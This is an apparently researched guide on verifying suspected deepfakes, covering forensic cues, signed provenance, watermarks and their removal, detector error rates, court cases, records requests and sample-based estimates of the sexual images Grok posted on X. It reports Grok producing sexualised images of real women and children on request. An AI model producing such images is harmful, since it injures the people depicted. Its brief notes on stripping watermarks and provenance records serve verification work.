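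Investigators can look for impossible details within an image or video, such as a ring that passes through a finger, or for conflicts with outside facts, such as an official who was chairing a public meeting when a video supposedly shows them giving a speech elsewhere. Conflicts with outside facts are better evidence, because generators now make fewer obvious mistakes and compression can make a real hand look wrong.

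Forensic experts look for more specific faults, such as a mouth that stays open on "m", "b" or "p", sounds people normally make by closing their lips. An analyst finds each of these sounds in the recording and checks whether the mouth closes in the matching frames. If it repeatedly stays open, someone has probably replaced the speech or altered the mouth. Marsh could try this on her direct download, but the forwarded clip has repeated frames, so a missed closure there might not be a sign of manipulation.

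An expert report ranks above a detector score because an expert can explain the findings and consider other causes. But the expert should state which faults would also appear in a badly compressed genuine recording, and whether the method can tell AI-made content from ordinary dubbing.

### Signed credentials

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes a standard for signed provenance records, which companies usually call Content Credentials. For an AI image, the process works roughly as follows:

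1. The generator writes statements about the image, such as when a model created it.
2. It computes hashes of the statements and of the image data.
3. It signs a record containing those hashes with the company's private key, and attaches a certificate naming the company.
4. A reader's software recomputes the hashes, then checks the signature and whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer.

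If someone edits the image in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new record that refers to the old one, so the reader may be able to trace the image from the generator through several edits.

A valid record shows that the holder of the key signed the statements about the file, but not that the statements are true. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode to put a valid signature on an AI-generated picture. A researcher should therefore check who signed a record, what it covers and whether the certificate is still valid.

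The records are also easy to lose. Screenshots and screen recordings don't capture them, many platforms discard them, and anyone can remove them with a free metadata tool. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a credentialed video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it did so in the description.

Rewald and colleagues see C2PA as a possible way to address unknown authorship, but note that courts have not yet adequately tested whether C2PA records are admissible as evidence.

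### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so it can survive the loss of metadata. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, is one of the best known. For images, one neural network slightly changes the pixels and another looks for the pattern. The changes are too small for people to notice, and the pattern is designed to survive ordinary cropping and compression.

SynthID works differently for text. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among possible next words or parts of words, called tokens. SynthID uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate random-looking scores. It then draws several candidates according to the model's usual probabilities and runs a knockout tournament in which higher scores win and the final winner becomes the next token. A single choice is too little evidence to go on, but over a few hundred words the average score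 is higher than chance, and someone with the key can measure the difference.

Dathathri and colleagues found in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) that their watermarking method works less well when the model has little choice of words, as when it names the capital of France. Thorough rewriting or translation also weakens the watermark.

Image watermarks can fail too. Heavy compression may damage them, and another AI model can redraw a picture so that it looks much the same but no longer carries the watermark. Researchers at the University of Waterloo built a tool, UnMarker, that removes many kinds of image watermark even if the user doesn't know how they work.

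A positive result also needs care. Someone can use a Google editing tool to remove a small stain from a wall in a genuine photograph and get back a picture with a SynthID mark. The mark correctly shows that a Google model processed the picture, but the event in it still happened. Anyone who wanted to discredit a real photograph could do this deliberately and circulate the marked copy. The best way to counter this is to find an earlier copy of the photograph.

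A missing watermark does not prove that a file is real. The maker may have used a model that adds no watermark, or may have removed the one it added. Suppose that half of 1,000 disputed videos are AI-made and that 30% of those still carry a readable watermark. A check would identify 150 of them, leaving 350 AI-made videos among the 850 with no readable watermark. Finding no watermark would therefore lower the chance that a video is AI-made only from 50% to 41%. SynthID's checker covers only generators that use SynthID, so "no SynthID found" is a more accurate log entry than "no watermark".

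### Detectors on material from the internet

A detector is trained on examples of real and artificial content and usually gives a score. Developers often report very high accuracy, but many of their tests use clean files from generators included in the detector's training.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had encountered online in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real item, so guessing gives 0.5. Compared with older tests, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better, but worse than forensic analysts.

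*Fit for Purpose?* reached similar conclusions with political deepfakes. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, while detectors from universities and government did relatively poorly. Simple changes to the files misled detectors, especially with video.

These results are a good reason to distrust an accuracy percentage on a vendor's website. They are less useful for predicting how well a new detector will work in December 2026, because generators and detectors have both changed. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* also included many items that somebody had already found suspicious, which are probably harder to classify than ordinary posts.

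Compression is a large part of why AI-made content is hard to identify. In *FaceForensics++* (2019), Rössler and colleagues reported that their best detector was 99% accurate on uncompressed videos and 81% on heavily compressed ones. The fakes in that test are now old, but compression still removes the fine detail in which generators often leave traces.

WITNESS has seen similar difficulties outside the laboratory. Its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force passes suspicious content from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic specialists. The files are often short, noisy copies that have gone through messaging apps, sometimes in languages that developers have neglected. WITNESS has since published the TRIED Benchmark, a set of criteria for detection tools that includes testing under such conditions and producing results that a non-expert can understand.

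Rewald and colleagues propose an "explainable-enough" standard for AI tools whose inner workings nobody can fully explain. Under this standard, the user keeps an audit trail that makes the method as reproducible as possible. For a detector, Marsh should log the product and version, the date, the settings, the hash of the file she submitted and the full result. She should also test the detector on genuine clips of the official at the same quality. If it flags half of those as AI-generated, its result for the disputed clip is weak evidence.

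They also warn that people may defer to a tool because it looks sophisticated. A score of 0.93 is usually just a number on the detector's own scale, but it can encourage this deference because it looks like a 93% probability that the content is fake.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real items. The chance that a flagged item is fake depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of fakes among the items tested.

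If one in five of 1,000 items is fake, there are 200 fakes and 800 real items. The detector flags 180 of the fakes and 80 of the real items, so a flagged item has a 69% chance (180/260) of being fake. If only one in twenty is fake, the detector flags 45 of the 50 fakes and 95 of the 950 real items. The chance that a flagged item is fake then falls to 32% (45/140), even though the detector's error rates are the same.

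In general, if p is the share of fakes, t the share of fakes the detector catches and f the share of real items it wrongly flags:

chance that a flagged item is fake = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The base rate of fakes will be lower for a newsroom that scans everything readers send in than for a fact-checker who tests only videos that the people in them have denied. If half of the denied videos are fake, the same detector's flag is right 90% of the time. But the researcher rarely knows the base rate, and she probably doesn't know the detector's error rates for this sort of file either, so it's sensible to calculate how often a flag would be right for several plausible values of both.

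If a second detector's errors were independent of the first one's, it would also flag, on average, 40.5 of the 45 fakes that the first one caught in the one-in-twenty example, but only 9.5 of the 95 false alarms. An item that both flagged would then be 81% likely to be fake.

But two detectors are rarely independent. Their developers may have trained them on the same public datasets, and the same compression damage may cause false positives in both. Suppose the second detector flags 43 of the 45 fakes and 76 of the 95 real items that the first flagged. It can still have the same overall error rates as the first, but an item that both flag has a 43/119, or 36%, chance of being fake, four percentage points higher than with the first detector alone. Five detectors on a website may add little more, particularly if some of them are versions of the same model.

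Evidence of a different kind is more useful. The official's diary, the March footage and a viewer's recording don't share the detectors' weaknesses.

### Real footage that people call fake

False positives can also do harm. In October 2023 Israel published a photograph of what it said was the burned body of a baby. A free detector called AI or Not labelled it AI-generated, and people used the result to argue that Israel had invented the image. According to 404 Media, the forensic expert Hany Farid examined the photograph and found no sign that AI had made it.

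Sometimes the accuser has no technical evidence. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally at Detroit's airport was AI-made. The claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had attended and news organisations had photographs and video from other positions.

A private conversation with only one recording is much harder to authenticate. In 2023 a rival politician released two audio clips in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to criticise his own party. Thiagarajan said they were fabricated. Rest of World sent them to WITNESS's specialists, who judged the second clip authentic but could not settle whether anyone had tampered with the first, which was short and noisy. His denial was therefore probably wrong about the second clip and unresolved for the first, so listing both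 as deepfakes in an incident database on his word alone would have been a bad mistake.

Rewald and colleagues call the general distrust of digital media "impostor bias". They worry that it will lead investigators to demand so much corroboration that they leave good evidence unused. That worry is fair, but an incident record about a deepfake claims that AI was involved, and "people can fake anything now" supports that claim no better than it supports a denial.

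A denial deserves more weight if it is specific. If the official says, "I never said that", Marsh can only note it, but if he or she says, "That is my March speech, and I was talking about road repairs", Marsh can look for the recording. She should also ask for the best available copy of the disputed video and search for other witnesses to the event, as she would if she were trying to prove the video was real.

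### The chain of generation

The "chain of generation" that Rewald and colleagues propose could cover the training data as well as the model and prompts. For a typical deepfake, a useful version would include:

- the model, its version and the account that used it
- the prompt or script, with settings and times
- the input files, such as a photograph or a sample of the person's voice
- the hash of each output
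- any later editing, up to the file that the poster uploaded

The maker of the fake video of the official might have used one tool to clone the voice from a council recording, another to change the mouth in the March speech to fit the new words, and an ordinary editor to add captions. A record from the voice company would prove only the first step. Later compression would also have changed the hash of the sound, so an analyst would need another way to compare the company's recording with Marsh's soundtrack.

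Training data would seldom help to prove that AI made this video. Companies rarely disclose what went into a general model, but the data might matter if the maker had trained a model specifically on the official's face.

The police have the best chance of getting the whole chain because they can seize the maker's computer. A maker who cooperates can hand over project files. A company may have logs, but outsiders usually can't see them without its help or a legal order. In the Anderegg case, the sender described the tool and the use of prompts in his messages.

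Occasionally the file itself contains a partial record of how the image was made, which an outsider can read. Some popular programs for running Stable Diffusion save the prompt, the model's identifier, the settings and the seed inside each PNG image. The seed is a number that determines the random noise from which the model starts. This information rarely survives an upload to a social network.

Anyone can type a false prompt into a file's metadata. But if the model is available, an analyst can enter the recorded prompt, seed and settings and see whether the model produces the same image, apart from tiny differences caused by using another computer. A close match is very strong evidence that the model made the image. But the analyst must also check for an input image, because the same program can start from a real photograph and change it only slightly. This test rarely works with commercial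 video services, which may not let users control the seed and often replace their models.

### The New Hampshire acquittal

A trial in New Hampshire shows why the law's definition of a deepfake matters. On 14 February 2025, a video appeared on the Instagram and Facebook accounts of Jaxen Cole, who is known for motorcycle stunts. The video, which was still online when the Laconia Daily Sun (2025) described it, used body-camera footage from a conversation at the Laconia police station. Prosecutors alleged that Cole had digitally altered the voice of Officer John Skehan. In the video, the officer asks about Cole "taking off" up a hill, then seems to tell him, "you are obviously the best at what you do". It was captioned with a question about whether "this cop" would be his valentine.

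In September 2025, Cole was indicted on two felony counts. The prosecutor, Alexander Smeaton, accused him of using "AI deepfakes to humiliate and harass" an officer for likes. The Laconia Daily Sun (2025) later reported that a court spokesperson had confirmed this was the first case under a state law that took effect in January. A year after the indictment, the jury found Cole not guilty (Martin, 2026, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*).

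Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, links the verdict to the difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated. The statute makes that explanation doubtful. New Hampshire General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* defines a deepfake as media in which someone's face, body or voice "has been digitally altered" to create certain false appearances. The definition doesn't require AI. In a case like Cole's, the prosecution has to prove that:

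1. the defendant knowingly created, distributed or presented the video;
2. digital alteration made an identifiable person appear to say something that person never said;
3. the defendant's purpose was to embarrass, harass, defame or otherwise harm that person.

The law exempts satire and parody, as well as material that depends substantially on a human impersonator and doesn't rely on AI. Whether AI was used could therefore have mattered if Cole had said that a person imitated the officer's voice. But before the trial his lawyer, Allison Ambrose, said the defence was that the video was constitutionally protected satire or parody, and that legislators had not meant the law to cover it.

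The police also had the original body-camera footage, although they declined to release it before the trial. Comparing the original with the altered version should show what Skehan really said, so a detector should not be needed. Purpose looks harder to prove, since the officer in the altered version mostly compliments Cole and the caption reads like a joke.

This makes purpose or parody a more likely explanation for the acquittal than AI origin, but that is still a guess. A not guilty verdict means the jury did not find every part of the offence proved beyond reasonable doubt. It doesn't show which part was not proved, and it isn't a finding that the video was genuine. An incident record should give the verdict, and include a reason only if the trial record or the jurors supply one.

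Kramer admitted orchestrating the Biden calls, but a New Hampshire jury still acquitted him in June 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Better forensic analysis of the voice would have made no difference to a point he had conceded. Captions, labels, replies and earlier posts may be the best evidence of what a poster intended, so researchers who hope their material will support a prosecution should save them as carefully as the video.

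### Wording for four levels of confidence

A researcher should grade the claim that a scene is false separately from the claim that AI made the content. In the invented case, the March footage could establish that the official never gave the speech, while the use of AI remained only probable. The wording below applies to the second claim.

| Level | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Generation records or a detailed admission that others have checked against the file; or a valid mark from an AI tool, plus evidence of what the tool changed | "AI generated the official's voice. The maker's project files contain the script and the cloned recording, which matches the posted video." |
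| Probable | At least two independent kinds of evidence, one of which points to AI and not just to a false scene | "AI probably generated the voice. The pictures come from a March speech with different words, and a forensic analyst found signs of voice cloning." |
| Possible | A credible denial, an unexplained flaw or a detector flag, without stronger support | "The official denies making the speech, and one detector flagged the video. It may be AI-made, but an impersonator or ordinary editing could also explain it." |
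| Undetermined | Too little material, or evidence that conflicts | "We do not know how the maker produced the video. Only a screenshot survives." |

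## Getting records from platforms and AI companies

J. Marsh still doesn't know who ran the account that posted the fake video of the local official, how many voters watched it or which tool produced the sound. Apart from the video's maker, probably only the platform and the AI companies have records she could use to find out.

### What the companies hold

The platform received the video before compressing it, so its copy may still contain a provenance record that Marsh's download lacks. The platform may also have the account's phone number or email address, the IP addresses used to log in, and the view count. Its removal log should show whether the poster, a moderator or an automated system took the story down.

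An IP address usually leads to an internet connection rather than a person. Mobile networks often share one address among many customers, so police also need the exact time and the port number, which separates those customers' connections. If the poster used a VPN, the address leads to the VPN company, which may have kept no records.

An AI company may have the prompts, the uploaded pictures or voice samples, and the outputs, all linked to an account. These records would supply much of the "chain of generation" that Rewald and colleagues want. But if the person who made the content ran a model on a home computer, no company has these records.

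Occasionally the prompt is public. X users replied to women's photographs and asked Grok, the chatbot built into the site, to undress them. *Put her in a bikini*, by the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM, describes at least five replies in which one user typed that phrase under pictures of different women. The prompts could still be read when the altered images were no longer visible. A researcher who finds such an image missing should still save the replies around it.

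### How long they keep it

*Closing cases with open-source* (White, 2023) points out that content that has disappeared from public view may survive in a platform's backups. In 2025 Meta told users that deleting everything they had posted could take up to 90 days. X warned police that posts deleted by users were generally unavailable and that it kept some login records only briefly.

OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, said in 2025 that they normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. Google kept Gemini conversations for 18 months by default, and those seen by human reviewers for up to three years. Anthropic could keep prompts and outputs for two years if its systems flagged them for breaking its rules. The longer period may not help Marsh, because a script for a fake political speech may look harmless, so it may not be flagged.

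Companies change how long they keep records, and most make exceptions for legal demands. A researcher should save a copy of the policy in force at the time and treat 30 days as the longest safe delay before requesting records. The safe delay for login records is much shorter.

### Stopping deletion

A preservation request is a demand that a company keep specified data while someone seeks legal access to it. Most binding kinds are available only to the authorities.

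| Route | Who can use it | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written request | Anyone | Asks the company to keep data voluntarily | No legal force |
| Data protection request (EU and UK) | The person depicted | Seeks a copy of their data, or asks the company to keep it for a legal claim | Rarely identifies the poster |
| Litigation hold | Someone suing or about to sue | Requires the other side to keep relevant records | May not bind a platform that isn't being sued |
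| US preservation request | Police and other US government bodies | Freezes existing records for 90 days, renewable | Seeing the records takes a separate legal demand |
| European Preservation Order | Judges, courts and prosecutors; other authorities with approval | Freezes data for 60 days, plus a possible 30 | Criminal cases only |
| Budapest Convention request | Authorities in member countries | Asks another country to have data preserved for at least 60 days | Disclosure usually takes a further request |
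| Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Qualifying researchers | Gives access to data on systemic risks | Not meant for identifying suspects |

A US preservation request covers only records that still exist when it arrives, so it can't recover login records that have already expired. A separate rule for child abuse material requires US companies to keep for a year whatever they report to the CyberTipline.

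Under the EU's GDPR and the similar British law, victims who need their personal data for a legal claim can ask a company to keep it even though the company no longer needs it. Researchers don't have this right, so the official could make this request about the fake video, but Marsh could ask only as a favor.

A litigation hold can cover a very large amount of data. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including those of users unconnected to the dispute. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new data ended that September. The order did not give researchers who study misuse access to the data.

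After a company preserves data, police or victims still have to obtain it. US police generally need a warrant to get the content of messages. People bringing civil cases can subpoena an account's registration data but usually can't get message content from the provider. English courts can order a company that became involved in someone else's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. A woman who took a selfie that was used to make a deepfake usually owns the copyright in the selfie, which in the United States may let her subpoena a platform for the identity of the person who posted the deepfake without first filing a lawsuit.

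### Requests across borders

More than half of criminal investigations now include a cross-border request for electronic evidence, according to Europol's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape* (2025). Traditionally, one government asks another to obtain the data through mutual legal assistance, a process that often takes many months. The Budapest Convention, the main cybercrime treaty, lets police have the data preserved while they wait. A newer UN convention, which countries began signing in October 2025, contains similar powers but needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

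The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one member state send orders directly to a company's representative in another. The company normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to life or safety (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026, *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*). Fines can reach 2% of worldwide turnover. Authorities can also issue orders on behalf of an accused person, which matters if the records might clear them.

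Orders for content or traffic data mostly require an offence with a possible sentence of at least three years. Orders for subscriber data, or for data needed only to identify a user, have no such threshold. The Regulation may therefore help police identify who ran an account even when the offence is too minor for them to demand the original video. It doesn't cover financial services, so police tracing a fraudster's payments need another way to get those records.

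The system started badly. In March the European Commission sent formal letters to 22 member states that had not reported full adoption of the accompanying directive, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission opens infringement procedures against member states* (2026). They included Ireland, where many large platforms have their European headquarters. The IT system for sending orders wasn't running on the day the Regulation took effect. The law firm Houthoff concluded in *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) that authorities could not yet formally submit orders, though some might try. Salgado and colleagues note that the rules allow other secure channels when the system is unavailable. Authorities unsure what to do can ask a support hub run by Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation.

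### Access for researchers

Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large. Since October 2025, researchers attached to a research organisation have been able to apply through a national regulator for non-public data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. A separate rule covers public data and is also open to researchers at nonprofits, so it suits some incident databases better.

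The request has to be for research on systemic risks in the EU. Marsh could request view counts and removal times for a study of how political deepfakes spread before removal. She couldn't use the request to learn the phone number of the person behind one account.

In *Sexualized images on X*, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch reports mixed success in using these rules to get data from Meta, X, and Apple's and Google's app stores, although it says it meets the conditions. It wanted the data for a system that detects "nudify" tools. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

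### The Grok cases in Britain

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X in early January 2026 after users had made large numbers of sexual images of real people with Grok. A week later, on 12 January, it opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risk and removed the images quickly. The data protection regulator then opened its own inquiry. Both inquiries concern the company's conduct, so it is up to the police to find the users who typed the prompts.

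*Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (Felicity, 2026), an IBTimes UK article, reports that by late September the police had not identified or prosecuted suspects in several cases, including one involving Jess Davies, a broadcaster who campaigns against online abuse. It describes three obstacles: anonymous accounts, difficulty getting information from X, and suspects abroad. A second IBTimes UK article, *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026), repeats this but relies on the first, so an editor should count them as one source.

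The account is plausible. In March, UN News (2026) described platforms around the world as slow or unwilling to share data with police, particularly across borders. But that doesn't confirm the details of the British cases. According to the headline of Felicity's article, X failed to hand over information, which could mean that X refused, that the records had expired, or that the police used the wrong procedure. Until there is confirmation from a police force or in a court document, anyone writing an incident record should say only that police reportedly had not obtained the data.

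The law may be part of the problem, because an agreement between Britain and the United States lets British authorities send orders directly to US companies only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. When Britain created its offence of sharing intimate images in 2023, the maximum was two years even for the more serious versions. Offences involving child abuse images easily pass the threshold. In *Grok, Nudification and Addressing Online Harms to Women and Girls*, Herdale (2026) writes that British officers also miss chances to identify offenders because digital skills are not yet a routine part of policing.

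Even the number of investigations is hard to establish. Greater Manchester Police's *Freedom of Information Request Reference No* (2026) reports no investigations into Grok images on X between 1 December and 13 January. But the force searched only its sexual offence records, using the keyword "AI". The search would have missed any case where an officer wrote "deepfake" or "Grok" without "AI", or recorded it as harassment.

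The FBI had an easier task in an American case because, unlike the British police, it already had a suspect and was dealing with a company in its own country. According to Court Watch's *FBI got Grok to hand over prompts used to create nonconsensual porn*, agents used a search warrant in January to get the Grok conversations of Simon Tuck, whom they accuse of harassing a couple he knew. They received prompts that had produced about 200 pornographic videos of a woman closely resembling the wife. Masnick and Bode say in *Grok stories* that X's own reports to the CyberTipline have also led to some US arrests over child abuse images made with Grok.

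Civil cases may produce more records. Britain's Online Safety Act gives victims no private right to redress, a solicitor told Computer Weekly, so they have to sue on other grounds. Jess Asato, a British MP, is suing over fake images of her made with Grok, and the company behind Grok has denied liability, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). If the case continues, the company may have to disclose relevant documents. In the United States, an amended lawsuit over about 7,000 child abuse images alleges that xAI failed to provide key evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Dies by Suicide After Using Grok AI* (2026).

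### What AI companies report about misuse

Some AI companies publish reports on users they have banned. The reports typically describe what the users were trying to do, how they used the model and who the company thinks they were. These reports are often the only public description of the prompts, but outsiders can't see the users' accounts, the full conversations or the cases the company chose to leave out.

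Readers can check some company reports more fully than others. In August 2024, OpenAI reported banning ChatGPT accounts used to write articles for an Iranian influence operation. Microsoft had already exposed the operation, and anyone could visit the operation's websites, but readers had to take OpenAI's word that ChatGPT had written the articles.

Anthropic's November 2025 report on a hacking campaign was harder to check. The company said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and that AI had done 80–90% of the work. It didn't name the targets. It later corrected the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Outsiders could hardly have found that mistake without the logs.

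Companies that report misuse of their models have reasons to look vigilant, and perhaps to make the models look powerful. Their reports may still be true, and a company that has read the prompts is a better source on them than a journalist who hasn't. But a database should label an incident taken from such a report "company-reported" and separate what the company observed (an account asked for 20 fake articles) from what it inferred (a government was paying for them). Even twenty news stories based on the report wouldn't change the label, but a victim's logs, a court filing or another company's own data might.

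### Stores of removed content

War-crimes investigators have long wanted a place to keep material that platforms remove. In 2020, Human Rights Watch called for an independent mechanism to preserve it. White proposes a permanent international body to standardise how investigators collect and use videos posted by the public.

One argument for a store is that platforms make mistakes. White recalls that Twitter suspended accounts reporting on Russian forces around Ukraine in 2022. The account holders blamed mass complaints by Russian bots. Twitter said it had no evidence of a coordinated attack, but it admitted the error and restored many of the accounts. Without a store, people may be able to destroy evidence just by complaining about it.

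A second argument is that a company may keep evidence that investigators can't reach. The Gambia, which is suing Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice, asked a US court for material that Facebook had removed from accounts linked to Myanmar's officials. A magistrate judge ordered Facebook to disclose it in September 2021, but a more senior judge reversed the order in December because US privacy law protected the material.

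Another reason to preserve synthetic content is that analysts may be able to examine it in five years with methods that don't exist today.

The objections are serious. A victim who has fought to remove a sexual deepfake may find it unbearable that a copy still exists. A store would also attract hackers, and governments might want to use it to find critics. In July 2025 hackers obtained about 72,000 images, including around 13,000 selfies and identity documents, from Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men. The company said it had kept the data to meet law-enforcement requirements on cyberbullying.

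A store of everything that platforms remove automatically would be much too broad. If the petition in Delhi is right, Meta's filters in India blocked even birthday greetings, so keeping everything they block would mean storing a lot of lawful speech for very little evidence.

An evidence store of limited scope seems justified for political fakes and fraudulent advertisements. India's 180-day rule and the EU's six-month rule for terrorist content show that lawmakers are willing to require temporary storage. The platform could hold the encrypted files, an independent body could hold the key, and a judge could decide requests for access from both prosecutors and defendants. Intimate images of adults should be stored only if the victim asks. Child abuse material should stay with the police and authorised hotlines.

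### A request for the invented case

Marsh should write to the platform on 18 June, as soon as she has her evidence in order, and give the same details to the police. If the platform is American and US authorities send a preservation request that day, the request will last until 16 September, and a renewal will extend it to 15 December. The EU's new orders weren't available in June.

A good request would contain:

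1. **The post:** story number 48213377, account number 7750912 and the full web address. The story went up on 16 June 2026 at 07:50:12 UTC and disappeared between 16:30 and 17:00.
2. **Marsh's copy:** its SHA-256 hash and a still frame, with a note that the platform's versions may have different hashes.
3. **The video:** the original upload with its metadata, every version shown to users, and any AI label or provenance record the platform detected.
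4. **The account:** registration details, and logins from 9 to 18 June with IP addresses, port numbers, times and devices.
5. **The audience:** total views and separate viewers, by hour and region, with the platform's definition of a view.
6. **The removal:** when it happened, who or what did it, and any complaints received beforehand.
7. **The reply:** a reference number, the date on which preservation ends, and a list of anything already deleted.

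Marsh should say that she is asking the platform to keep the records, not to send them to her. The police version should add the offence, the case number and the legal power and, if the law allows, ask the platform not to alert the account holder. Neither version needs to ask for the names of everyone who watched. A demand for "all data" is easier to refuse and would put uninvolved voters' details into a case file.

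If she finds a clue to which voice-cloning tool was used, she can write to the company behind it too. That letter should include the soundtrack and a transcript, not just a hash, and ask about outputs created before 07:50 on 16 June. If either company replies that the records are gone, she should file the reply with its date, so that a later investigator knows which records were missing and when.

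## Estimating how much there was

A preservation request can protect the records of one video, but it does little to show how many sexual images Grok posted on X around the start of 2026. Nobody could save or look at them all, so the practical way to estimate the total is to examine a sample and scale up the result.

The surge began on 31 December 2025, after Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many users had asked it to undress women, and sometimes children, in real photographs. X limited the feature to paying users on about 8 January and announced tighter restrictions a week later.

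### The published counts

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly over 11 days from 29 December. It classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, including 101 (0.5%) that probably showed children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results table, which scales these counts up to an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that probably showed children.

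The table lists the analysis as AI-assisted, but a CCDH spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed". Both could be true if people checked what the software had flagged.

Conger and colleagues at The New York Times made a separate count. They got the total number of images from Tweet Binder, an analytics company. They also ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and people checked a selection of the results.

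*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images from the week the surge began. Google's Gemini model classified the images, and a manual check of 100 agreed with its percentages, though a check that small could easily be off by ten percentage points.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) covers a later period, after X had introduced its restrictions. The researchers used ten accounts to open Grok's public replies page at random times and collected about 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 included an image by Grok.

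| Count | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | Random sample of 20,000 | 65% sexualised |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 from seven of the nine days | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Images in 50,041 conversations | 3% were sexual images of real people that users had explicitly requested |

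Chance can't explain the gap between 65% and 41%, because it would typically shift the result from a random sample of 525,000 by about a tenth of a percentage point. But the Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, whereas the CCDH counted men, women and children.

The difference between the 65% and 3% figures also doesn't measure the effect of X's restrictions, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition. They had no comparable data from before the restrictions, so they couldn't tell whether the share had risen or fallen. Their method gives a share and not a total, because each visit returned about 20 recent conversations however busy Grok was.

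Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Multiplying that rate by the length of the surge would give an unreliable total because Grok's output was changing quickly.

### Working out one estimate

The CCDH's table implies a total of about 4.62 million images, so each of the 20,000 in the sample stands for about 231. The 101 images that probably showed children therefore represent 101 × 231, or about 23,300.

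A different random sample would have contained a few more or a few less. When something is rare, the number found in a large random sample typically varies by about its square root, which here is 10. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far in each direction:

101 ± 1.96 × √101 = 81 to 121

Multiplying both ends of the interval by 231 gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. If many teams drew their own samples and did this calculation, about 95% of their intervals would contain the number that the same classification would find in all 4.62 million images.

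The margin is about 20% either way. For all sexualised images it is only about 1%, because that estimate is based on 12,995 examples. Halving a margin takes a sample about four times as large. Even if 3,000 random images include none of a certain type, the true share could still be about 1 in 1,000, or 4,600 images in 4.6 million.

### What the interval leaves out

The interval covers only the luck of the draw. Other errors can be much larger, and a bigger sample wouldn't reduce them.

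The CCDH's sampling frame, the list from which it drew its sample, may have missed some images. Suppose 5% of Grok's posts, or about 243,000, had disappeared before anyone listed them. If 0.5% of those showed sexualised children, as in the sample, the estimate would rise by only 1,200. If the share was 5% because users or moderators had mainly removed the worst images, the estimate would rise by 12,000, well beyond the top of the interval.

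A late start worsens the bias towards long-lived posts that also affects daily checks. On 15 January, 29% of the 101 sampled images of children were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Someone who could examine only the posts still up that day would have found about 29 of these images and might have estimated a total of fewer than 7,000.

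The frame also left out images people made privately. The January restrictions didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, and Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation linked the app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. The estimate of 23,000 therefore covers only public posts on X.

When researchers know how many items are missing, they can calculate the lowest and highest possible shares. Fontana and colleagues couldn't retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, probably because users had deleted them or X had removed them. The share of all 51,477 conversations that met the definition would be 2.96% if none of these did and 5.75% if all of them did.

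Classifier error can matter just as much. In the same study, an AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, but a human reviewer confirmed only 1,526. Without that review, the team would have reported 5.3% instead of 3.05%.

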